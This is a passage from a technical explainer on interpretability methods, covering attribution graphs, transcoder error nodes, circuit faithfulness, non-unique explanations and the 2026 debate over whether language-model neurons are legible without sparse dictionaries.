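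A low score is also hard to interpret. A linear probe can miss much of what a decoder with a ReLU recovers, as in the scheme that stores two features in one number. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low linear score does not show that a feature is absent. To argue that a model lacks some information, researchers would also have to try more flexible probes. If one of those succeeded, they would need a control task to check whether the probe had learned the task itself instead of reading the information from the model.

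## Do circuit diagrams show the computation the model performs?

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve the Texan capital, or it may use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. A probe could show that the activations contain "Texas", and a patch could show that this information affects the answer. A circuit diagram is meant to show more, including the important parts of the computation and which of them influence which others.

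Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew such a diagram for this prompt. It has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and also direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that Claude combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut. But the researchers traced the diagram through a substitute model rather than Claude itself, and then simplified the result several times.

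### How researchers build an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the procedure, which extends earlier work in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). They begin by replacing the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The imitation of the third layer's output, for example, is

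ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the activities of the latents at each layer and the D's are learned matrices.

This step loses whatever the transcoder does not reproduce. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with about 235 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

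Next, researchers fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream at the values the model computed for this prompt. This makes the direct influence of one latent on another linear, but the graph can't show why the model attended to one token and not another, which is sometimes the whole question. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when World War II ended and offered three dates, of which (B) was 1945. The graph traced the answer "B" to latents that respond to text following "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right date, because attention had done that part of the computation.

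They then add error nodes equal to the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 on this prompt and the transcoder outputs 7. The error node adds the missing 3, so the substitute matches the MLP exactly. If a small intervention raises the MLP's output to 20 but the transcoder's only to 16, the error node still adds 3, and the substitute gives 19 instead of 20. The exact match on the original prompt is guaranteed by how the error nodes are defined, so it is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Error nodes also have no incoming arrows, so the diagram doesn't show what produced their values.

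With everything linear, the strength of an arrow is again the earlier latent's activity multiplied by a weight, which now adds up all the direct routes between the two latents through the residual stream and the frozen attention. The arrows into a latent add up to its total input before its activation threshold is applied. But the graph includes only latents that are active on the prompt, and inactive latents can matter too. For example, Claude has latents for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. To explain why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, the researchers had to compare that prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" to learn which latents were missing from the graph.

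The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth. For one prompt about an acronym, they report how this trade-off changes with the pruning threshold. The completeness score is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from latents still in the graph.

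| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Finally, people group the remaining latents by hand into "supernodes" such as "Texas" or "say a capital", because single latents are often too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. Grouping hides the differences between latents, and the labels can be wrong. Even in simple addition, the researchers at first thought a latent represented sums ending in 5, when it represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

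The published diagrams usually show only part of the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as latents for "this is a maths problem". The completeness scores therefore apply to a larger graph than the one most readers see.

### What the error nodes contribute

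For some prompts, error nodes make the graph useless. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request, written in scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software, and Claude refused. They could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

An earlier kind of circuit can depend heavily on SAE errors. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They treated each latent and each SAE error as a node and looked for the nodes that help the model make verbs agree with their subjects.

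To measure a node's importance, one can run the model on "The teacher", give the node the value it has on "The teachers", and see how far the model's preference shifts from "is" to "are". Doing this for every node would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effect from the slope of the output:

estimated effect = slope at the original value × change in the node

Estimating an effect from the slope at the starting value can fail when the slope changes between the two values. If the output is ReLU(a − 1) and a changes from 0 to 3, the true effect is 2, but the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimate is also 0. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the slope over ten points between the two values. In this example, the average slope is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, much closer to the true effect.

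They then kept the most important nodes, set all the others to their average values, and calculated

faithfulness = (score of the circuit − score with every node averaged) ÷ (score of the full model − score with every node averaged)

A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 performs as well as the full model, and one with a faithfulness of 0 performs no better than a model whose nodes are all set to their averages. SAE circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. However, later work reviewed in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found circuits over MLP activations that were as sparse as SAE circuits.

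The small number of nodes is partly misleading, because each error node contributes a vector of 512 numbers, while a latent contributes only one. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream error nodes, the model's performance collapsed and no circuit could fully restore it. Removing the error nodes for the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. *RelP* (2025), which finds circuits in the same SAEs by a different method, reports the same pattern.

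The circuit that people interpreted was also less faithful than the headline result suggests. To keep the labelling manageable, Marks and colleagues used a stricter threshold for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where a clause separates the subject from its verb. This left 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21, which means about four-fifths of the performance depends on something outside the circuit. In their plausible account of the circuit, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause that follows it, and others promote the matching verb form.

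Ablating only a few of the circuit's most important nodes eliminated the model's ability to do the task, even with all the error nodes left in place. A circuit can therefore contain parts the model needs without containing enough of them to do the task.

An incomplete circuit can also be useful. Marks and colleagues studied a classifier that was meant to recognise professions but was trained on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. After they ablated latents that a person judged irrelevant to profession, accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, such as male nurses, rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. They only had to find enough of the latents related to gender, not explain fully how the classifier worked.

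### Testing a graph against the model

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers can test it by intervening on that model. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the latents for Dallas. The Texas latents became less active, while those for "say a capital" hardly changed, as the graph predicted. When they instead suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, because a model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin should not have changed its answer in this way.

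Other tests are easier to pass than they look. Ameisen and colleagues intervene on a cross-layer latent by holding the MLP outputs at altered values across a chosen range of layers, while keeping the attention patterns fixed. Under these conditions, the direct effect of one latent on the next nearly always agrees with the graph, because both come from the same weights. If the graph shows latent A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A will reduce B almost automatically. The effects on C and on the model's answer are the informative results.

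Setting a group of latents to zero often changed the output too little, so the researchers set the group's activity to a negative multiple of its usual value. They usually tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. A successful test of this kind is much better evidence for the direction of an influence than for its size.

Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated the first latent in each pair and compared the actual effect on the second with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. Some of that agreement may be automatic, for the reason just given.

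They also made the same change in the substitute and in the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences accumulated over more layers, and the sizes of the changes diverged even more than their directions. A short path in a graph is therefore more trustworthy than a long one, unless somebody has tested the long one separately. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse at matching the original's response to the change, although they reconstructed activations better.

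Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they call these cases a biased sample. The cases can show that a mechanism exists in Claude, but not how common it is. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, reports that researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and two other organisations have since replicated and extended the method.

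### The right outputs from a different mechanism

Even a transcoder with no error on its training data could compute its outputs differently from the MLP. A 2025 research note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, which its writers call very preliminary, demonstrates this with a toy network that computes absolute values.

A sparsity penalty can lead a transcoder to represent a computation that the network doesn't perform. Suppose a network receives two numbers and outputs the absolute value of each, handling them separately, and the input (3, 4) is very common in the training data. A faithful transcoder needs two latents for this input, with activities of 3 and 4, which total 7. A single latent that responds to this particular input and outputs 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives the same answer with a total activity of 5. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the single latent, although the network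 has no unit that detects the pair.

The difference appears when the input changes. If the first number rises to 3.1, the network outputs (3.1, 4). If the memorising latent reads its input along the same direction (0.6, 0.8), its activity rises to 5.06 and it outputs about (3.04, 4.05). Both numbers increase because the latent's output can only move along one line.

The note explores a possible repair called Jacobian matching. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the network and the memorising latent at (3, 4), the tables are

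network: (1, 0), (0, 1)

latent: (0.36, 0.48), (0.48, 0.64)

Training can penalise differences between the two tables as well as between the outputs. A single latent can never produce the network's table, so the penalty pushes the transcoder towards using two latents. The transcoder then responds correctly to small changes near its training data, but may still respond wrongly to large ones.

Training also pushes cross-layer transcoders toward unfaithful circuits. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, studies a toy network that computes a logical function in several steps. A transcoder trained on this network replaced those steps with a sum of single-step circuits that gave the same outputs.

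Suppose one MLP layer in a model turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and a later one turns "Texas" into "Austin". A transcoder could use two latents, one per step. But a cross-layer latent for "Dallas" can write "Texas" at the first layer and "Austin" at the second, reproducing both outputs with one active latent instead of two. If the penalty is activity times output length, and each output has length one, this lowers the penalty from 2 to about 1.41. The graph would then show a direct arrow from Dallas to Austin, even though the model took two steps.

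Ameisen and colleagues noticed something similar in a real graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When each layer had its own transcoder, the graph showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the repeated Copenhagen latents into the first layer, which hid this interaction. Collapsing them makes the graph easier to read and can prevent one missing latent from breaking a long chain. But if the model really does use this repeated reinforcement, the simpler graph misrepresents it.

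Because cross-layer transcoders are biased towards short paths, the path through Texas is more convincing than the direct arrows from Dallas to Austin. Claude may well have a shortcut, but the tool could also have produced those arrows without one.

### How many explanations pass the same test

Researchers usually find one circuit and test whether it is good enough. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) instead trained networks small enough that they could search through the possible circuits and count how many passed the test. One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

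They found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that gave every correct answer on their own. They then tried to interpret each circuit by labelling its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, to match the neurons' activity. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid labellings, which gave about 45,500 explanations in total.

Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and searched for it in the network. An algorithm passes if patching its supposed variables from one input to another always changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts. The proportion of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy, and a perfect score is often researchers' main evidence that a network implements an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested two different algorithms for XOR. Both got perfect scores, and there were 159 ways to locate them in the network.

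A constructed example shows how two circuits can both pass the first test. Take a network with inputs a and b and four hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), h₃ = ReLU(a − b), h₄ = ReLU(b − a)

output = ½(h₁ − 2h₂) + ½(h₃ + h₄)

The first half of the network computes "at least one input, but not both", and the second computes "a without b, or b without a". Each half contributes ½ when the inputs differ and 0 otherwise. If any output above ¼ counts as a yes, either half alone gives the correct answer for every input, so a researcher could present either one as the circuit, even though the network uses both. Checking what the omitted half contributes would expose the mistake, because without it the output for differing inputs falls from 1 to ½.

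As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid way to locate an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

These counts probably exaggerate the practical disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count an algorithm as a separate explanation each time it appears in a different part of the network, and some circuits may differ only by a neuron that hardly matters. The number of explanations also fell as networks were trained on more logic gates at once, up to about four, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Large language models have far more tasks than these networks, which may reduce the number of explanations, but also far more neurons, which may increase it.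 In a somewhat larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can run the full count on a language model, so we don't know which effect is larger.

Finding an algorithm in a network is even easier if the search may use any mapping between the two. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can align any neural network with any algorithm. They also tested language models with random weights, which cannot do the task in which John gives something to Mary. Their mappings still reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy for an algorithm that solves it.

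The mapping succeeds by acting as a codebook. Suppose that a layer's activations differ for every input and that, for each possible output, some activation produces it. The codebook can then pair every combination of the algorithm's variables with an activation that makes the later layers give the required answer. To "change a variable", researchers look up the new combination and insert its activation. Every intervention then gives the required answer, but the codebook has done the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

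Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem a dilemma because a simple mapping may miss variables that the network stores in a complicated way, while a powerful one can find variables that the network does not have. Causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, has no rule for how powerful the mapping should be.

### Ways to rule explanations out

One reply is to restrict the mapping, usually to a linear one. A linear mapping can't memorise an arbitrary codebook, so its success is more informative. But this restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis and would miss any variable the network stores nonlinearly. Running the same search on an untrained network also helps, as it does with probes.

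Méloux and colleagues restricted the mapping to yes-or-no variables in groups of neurons and still found many explanations. Choosing the simplest did not narrow them to one. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations that assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Accepting several explanations is reasonable for predicting or controlling a model, but less satisfactory for determining whether Claude thought of Texas.

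Researchers can also test the explanation on new kinds of input. The memorising latent for (3, 4) would fail such a test. But Georg Lange, one of the researchers who studied unfaithful cross-layer transcoders, points out that even perfect agreement on new inputs would not show that the explanation describes the model's computation. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method children learn at school. No test of their answers would distinguish them, even though a diagram of one would misdescribe how the other works.

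Interventions in the original model can tell such cases apart because they test the intermediate steps. Birardi and Paulo (2026) ran these tests on a much larger scale than the early case studies in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They built graphs for Gemma 2 2B and wrote rules that automatically group latents by how they respond to a few related prompts. For the Dallas prompt, the rules sorted 458 of 1,182 latents into eight groups, including "Texas" and "say Austin".

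To test the groups, the researchers suppressed the latents for one state and amplified those for another, then checked whether Gemma named the second state's capital. They left the attention patterns free to change, so the outcome was less predetermined than in the earlier tests. As a control, they did the same with equal numbers of random latents from the same layers. They repeated the experiment with three other kinds of question.

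| Question | Successful swaps, labelled groups | Successful swaps, random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% |

For the capitals, choosing latents by their influence in the graph while ignoring their labels succeeded only 4.2% of the time, so the labels do contain information about what the latents do in Gemma. In a smaller comparison, the automatic groups changed the answer to Austin for 40 of the other 49 states, and handmade groups did so for 38.

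The success rates are inflated because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups and many strengths for each pair and counted only the best result. They did the same for the random latents, so the gap between the columns is more reliable than the percentages.

The swaps also test the diagram's labels more than its arrows. Some of the combinations include the latents for the answer itself, and amplifying "say Austin" could make the model say "Austin" whether or not it normally reaches that answer through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues' swap of Texas for California in Claude is a better test of the two-step path because it changed only the middle step.

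Image generators allow a different check, because people can judge the results by eye. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built about 150 attribution graphs for the image model FLUX.1 and tested the hypotheses they suggested by changing latents while the model generated pictures. Annotators compared the pictures without knowing which ones the researchers had altered. In one experiment, the researchers tried to override the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Changing a set of latents chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the colour latent alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of latents chosen because they tend to be active together. The second comparison tests the graph's arrows more directly, because both sets contained related latents but only one was chosen using the graph's information about which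 latents influence the colour.

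## Are a model's own neurons legible without a dictionary?

Researchers trace most attribution graphs through transcoders because they believe that a model's own neurons are too tangled to read. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that this belief is mistaken and that most neurons can be studied directly. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to spread the belief as a co-author of *Zoom In* (2020), which presented some of the best-known examples of tangled neurons. If the new essay is right, sparse dictionaries such as transcoders addressed a problem that came mostly from weak tools and one atypical network.

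### The cat, the car and the dog

The most famous example is the neuron in Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a news report on the essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, 高 (2026) writes that Cammarata's team re-examined this neuron and concluded that it detects V shapes. A fox's face, a burst of flame and the spray from a fireboat activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it.

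Earlier researchers relied on images synthesised to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. The training data contain many cats and dogs, so the synthesis tended to add whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron. A newer method constrains the synthesised images to activate the network much as real images do, and it also searches for images that suppress the neuron.

The other example is the circuit *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. A car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs, and Cammarata and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature among unrelated neurons for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to 高, tracing and ablation showed that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which is useful for recognising both dogs and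 cars. Cammarata knows of no second published circuit with the pattern that superposition was meant to explain.

These new readings are plausible, but a label as broad as "V shapes" can fit many things after the fact. Correctly predicting new images is stronger evidence for a label than fitting the old ones, so the fireboats and wheels are better evidence than the cats and cars, if the team predicted them before looking.

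Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also legible, though the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car.

This shows that a network can be legible without a dictionary, but a different network had puzzled researchers. Engineers had developed the improvements to help deep layers learn, and legibility was a side effect. For the original architecture, Cammarata argues instead that even the least legible neurons had only grown into "reasonable, adjacent territory".

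In another experiment, which 高 describes, Cammarata reduced an early layer of Inception v1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Each of the ten neurons was readable, although superposition might lead one to expect muddled ones. They were broader than before, and one of them replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. However, Elhage and colleagues' toy networks packed features together only when the features were rare. Curves appear in almost every photograph, so the theory may not predict much superposition in this layer anyway.

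### How a neuron comes to respond to several things

Cammarata offers recursive generalization as an alternative explanation for polysemantic neurons. As training continues, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last cases would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

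A chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so this idea is hard to refute by looking at a finished neuron. Snapshots from training are a better test because they show whether the neuron began responding to the intermediate cases in the right order. Cammarata reports that it did in every example examined so far.

Even a sensible history may not help someone who wants to use the neuron, because when the neuron is active, the text may contain "iy" or be about home repairs, and we can't tell which from the history.

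### Counting a neuron's jobs

For language models, Cammarata counts "poles" instead of whole neurons. Many recent models compute a neuron's activation from two weighted sums of the MLP's input, g and u:

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g ÷ (1 + e^(−g))

If g is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −3 and u is 2, the activation is only −0.3, so g works roughly like a gate that is open when g is positive and nearly closed when g is negative. The neuron then adds its activation a, multiplied by a fixed vector w, to the residual stream. Positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions and often occur on different text, so each sign is a separate pole.

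In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

The 2023 figures were very different. When Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

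It is hard to tell how much of this change comes from the networks themselves. The 2023 studies examined older and smaller models with cruder tools. The unit being scored has also changed. A neuron that responds to dates at one pole and to surnames at the other now counts as two clean poles. Scoring the poles separately is partly justified, since later layers can tell them apart by sign, but it makes a high score easier to reach.

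The percentage also depends on how much weak activity one includes. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against taking the number too precisely. Looking only at strong activity in smaller samples, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

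It is even harder to judge what counts as one job. An automatic tool classed the Titanic neuron as having unrelated jobs. On inspection, the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool used only earlier words, so it missed this. The correction seems right, but if people re-examine only the neurons that look messy, nearly all the corrections will raise the score. To avoid this, they would have to look equally hard for hidden second jobs in neurons already classed as clean.

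### Removing the weakest neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the essay, tests the claim with more definite measures on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on the essay.

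For each token, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The next-token loss rose by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2.0, it would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. This increase is measured against the intact model, a stricter baseline than the zeroed layer used in many "loss recovered" scores for SAEs.

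The result shows that few neurons matter much for any one token, but not that a person can understand those neurons. And 320 neurons per layer is still a lot compared with SAEs, many of which have fewer than 100 active latents.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous research group inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that the test had left untouched one shared expert, which is active on every token. With that expert's neurons included, the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. If one ranks all the neurons together, the model needs 12% to stay within the same rise in loss.

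The group then measured how many neurons 23 open models need for a 2.9% rise. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
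|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

So "sparser" is accurate for the percentage but not the count. The count is what matters for a full account of how a model predicts one token, because nobody can read 286,000 labels, even if every one is correct. Neither figure is decisive for explaining a single behaviour, because most of those neurons may have nothing to do with it.

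The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sent only legal text to one expert, even an unselective neuron there would seem to specialise in law. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. The group has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

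### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each. They tested the descriptions in several ways.

In the detection test, a language model read a description of a neuron and judged whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the non-activating passages were random text. If half of the passages activate the neuron, guessing would score 50%. The same easy comparison makes SAE labels look more accurate than they are. A description such as "text about Colorado" would score well even if the neuron responded only to Colorado's sports teams, because random text seldom mentions Colorado.

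The simulation test is harder. A language model uses the description to predict the neuron's activity token by token, and the researchers put the predicted values into the network in place of the real ones. They then calculate

share restored = (loss with the neuron ablated − loss with predicted activity) ÷ (most of that damage that could be restored)

Where neurons were strongly active, the descriptions recovered 73% of the restorable part of the loss increase caused by ablation. For example, if ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of this is restorable, the description recovers about 0.006. This measure is better evidence than detection because a prediction helps only if it gets the activation strength right at the tokens where the neuron matters to the network's output. But the percentage is higher than it would be for everything the neuron does, because it counts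 only strong activity and only the restorable loss.

In the last test, the agents used a description to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. They would be unlikely to manage this with a wrong description. The test is less informative about how the neuron responds to ordinary text, and the whiskers in the old synthetic images show that the strongest possible input can mislead.

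To decide how many functions a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues examine its connections as well as the text that activates it. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then group cases with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

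Grouping by connections is less arbitrary than asking whether two passages seem related, because it relies on how the model uses the neuron. The researcher still has to decide how similar two sets of connections must be and how much a rare mode should count. One neuron in the paper represents Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. That mode has little effect on an average over ordinary text, but it would matter a great deal to anyone using the neuron to detect Colorado in a weather report.

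### What a neuron writes

A neuron that responds to unrelated texts may still have the same effect in each. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written during a fellowship at Anthropic, therefore examines what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An existing automatic description of the neuron, based on the text that activates it, does not mention John.

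Under superposition, a neuron can represent unrelated concepts, such as cats and cars. But a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector. If it used the same sign of activation for cats and cars, it would promote both whenever it activated with that sign, and other neurons would have to cancel the wrong one. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

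That is a narrower claim than "99% of neurons have one meaning". The "John" neuron counts as clean by this standard, although using it to search for discussions of the Bible would also return text about password crackers. The figure also depends on the tool that translates a neuron's vector into concepts, and on how one judges which concepts are unrelated.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread across many neurons and still be legible. A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained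 classifiers.

### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as those made of SAE features. This contradicts Marks and colleagues' earlier results, which had suggested that neuron circuits need many more nodes. Arora, Wu and colleagues also found that about 100 neurons are enough to control subject-verb agreement.

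A neuron circuit also avoids a major weakness of attribution graphs. The neurons in a layer add up exactly to the MLP's output, so the graph needs no error nodes and no substitute for the MLP. Other simplifications remain. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe the tracing method, which scores each neuron by

attribution = the neuron's activation × the slope of the output with respect to it

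The slope calculation treats the network's nonlinear functions as fixed multipliers for the given prompt. It also ignores the neuron's influence on attention patterns, so the graph still leaves attention unexplained. Neurons below a threshold are then dropped.

*ADAG* automates the grouping and naming of nodes, which people otherwise do by hand. It groups neurons by the input tokens that drive them and the output words they promote. For questions about the capital of the state containing a city, it recovered interpretable groups for the familiar steps, including "Texas" and "say Austin". Because ADAG works on neurons, a cross-layer transcoder could not have produced these steps. This makes the two-step path that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude more credible.

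The same work shows a limit of the usual way to label neurons, which is to read a short snippet around the token where a neuron is most active. Arora and colleagues took 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much of each neuron's activity came from the eight preceding tokens. Those tokens explained the activity well only in the first three layers. In later layers, a label based on a snippet may describe text that appears near the neuron's peak activity rather than what causes it.

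### Labels that change with the text

Any label also depends on which collection of text the researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences with the highest values on a unit they called neuron 221. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events. Those from a collection of novels were about people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each collection alone would have suggested a convincing label. The average neuron in the study had 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

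Suppose, for example, that the unit measures the first of an activation's two coordinates, and that Quora questions lie near (2, 5) and Wikipedia sentences near (2, −5). The top question might be at (3, 5) and the top Wikipedia sentence at (3, −5). Other questions near (3, 5) will resemble the top one, because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the top questions form a coherent group. The top Wikipedia sentences form a different one, and neither group shows what the first coordinate means in general.

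The result only partly applies to the 2026 debate, because Bolukbasi and colleagues' "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final activation rather than hidden units of an MLP. One would not expect such coordinates to be more meaningful than the random directions that scored equally well. But the lesson about text applies to hidden units too. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* whether Goodfire's descriptions would still work on gibberish, on tokens that make models behave strangely, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on attempts to bypass its safety training. These are good tests because people most want an explanation of a model when its input is unusual.

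Other studies are less favourable to neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) reports that even neurons strongly associated with one concept consistently respond to others, and that different concepts tend to produce different ranges of activity with little overlap. If so, a description based only on a neuron's strongest activity may be accurate about one concept but omit the rest. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in the older vision model AlexNet with principal components and finds the components more complete and easier to interpret. This is evidence against using neurons for every model, though Cammarata's argument would also suggest that neurons work poorly in older architectures.

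### What legible neurons imply about superposition

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one explanation for it. A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose two neurons store two features along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are at right angles and there are no more features than neurons, so nothing is in superposition. Recursive generalization could also produce neurons that look polysemantic without superposition.

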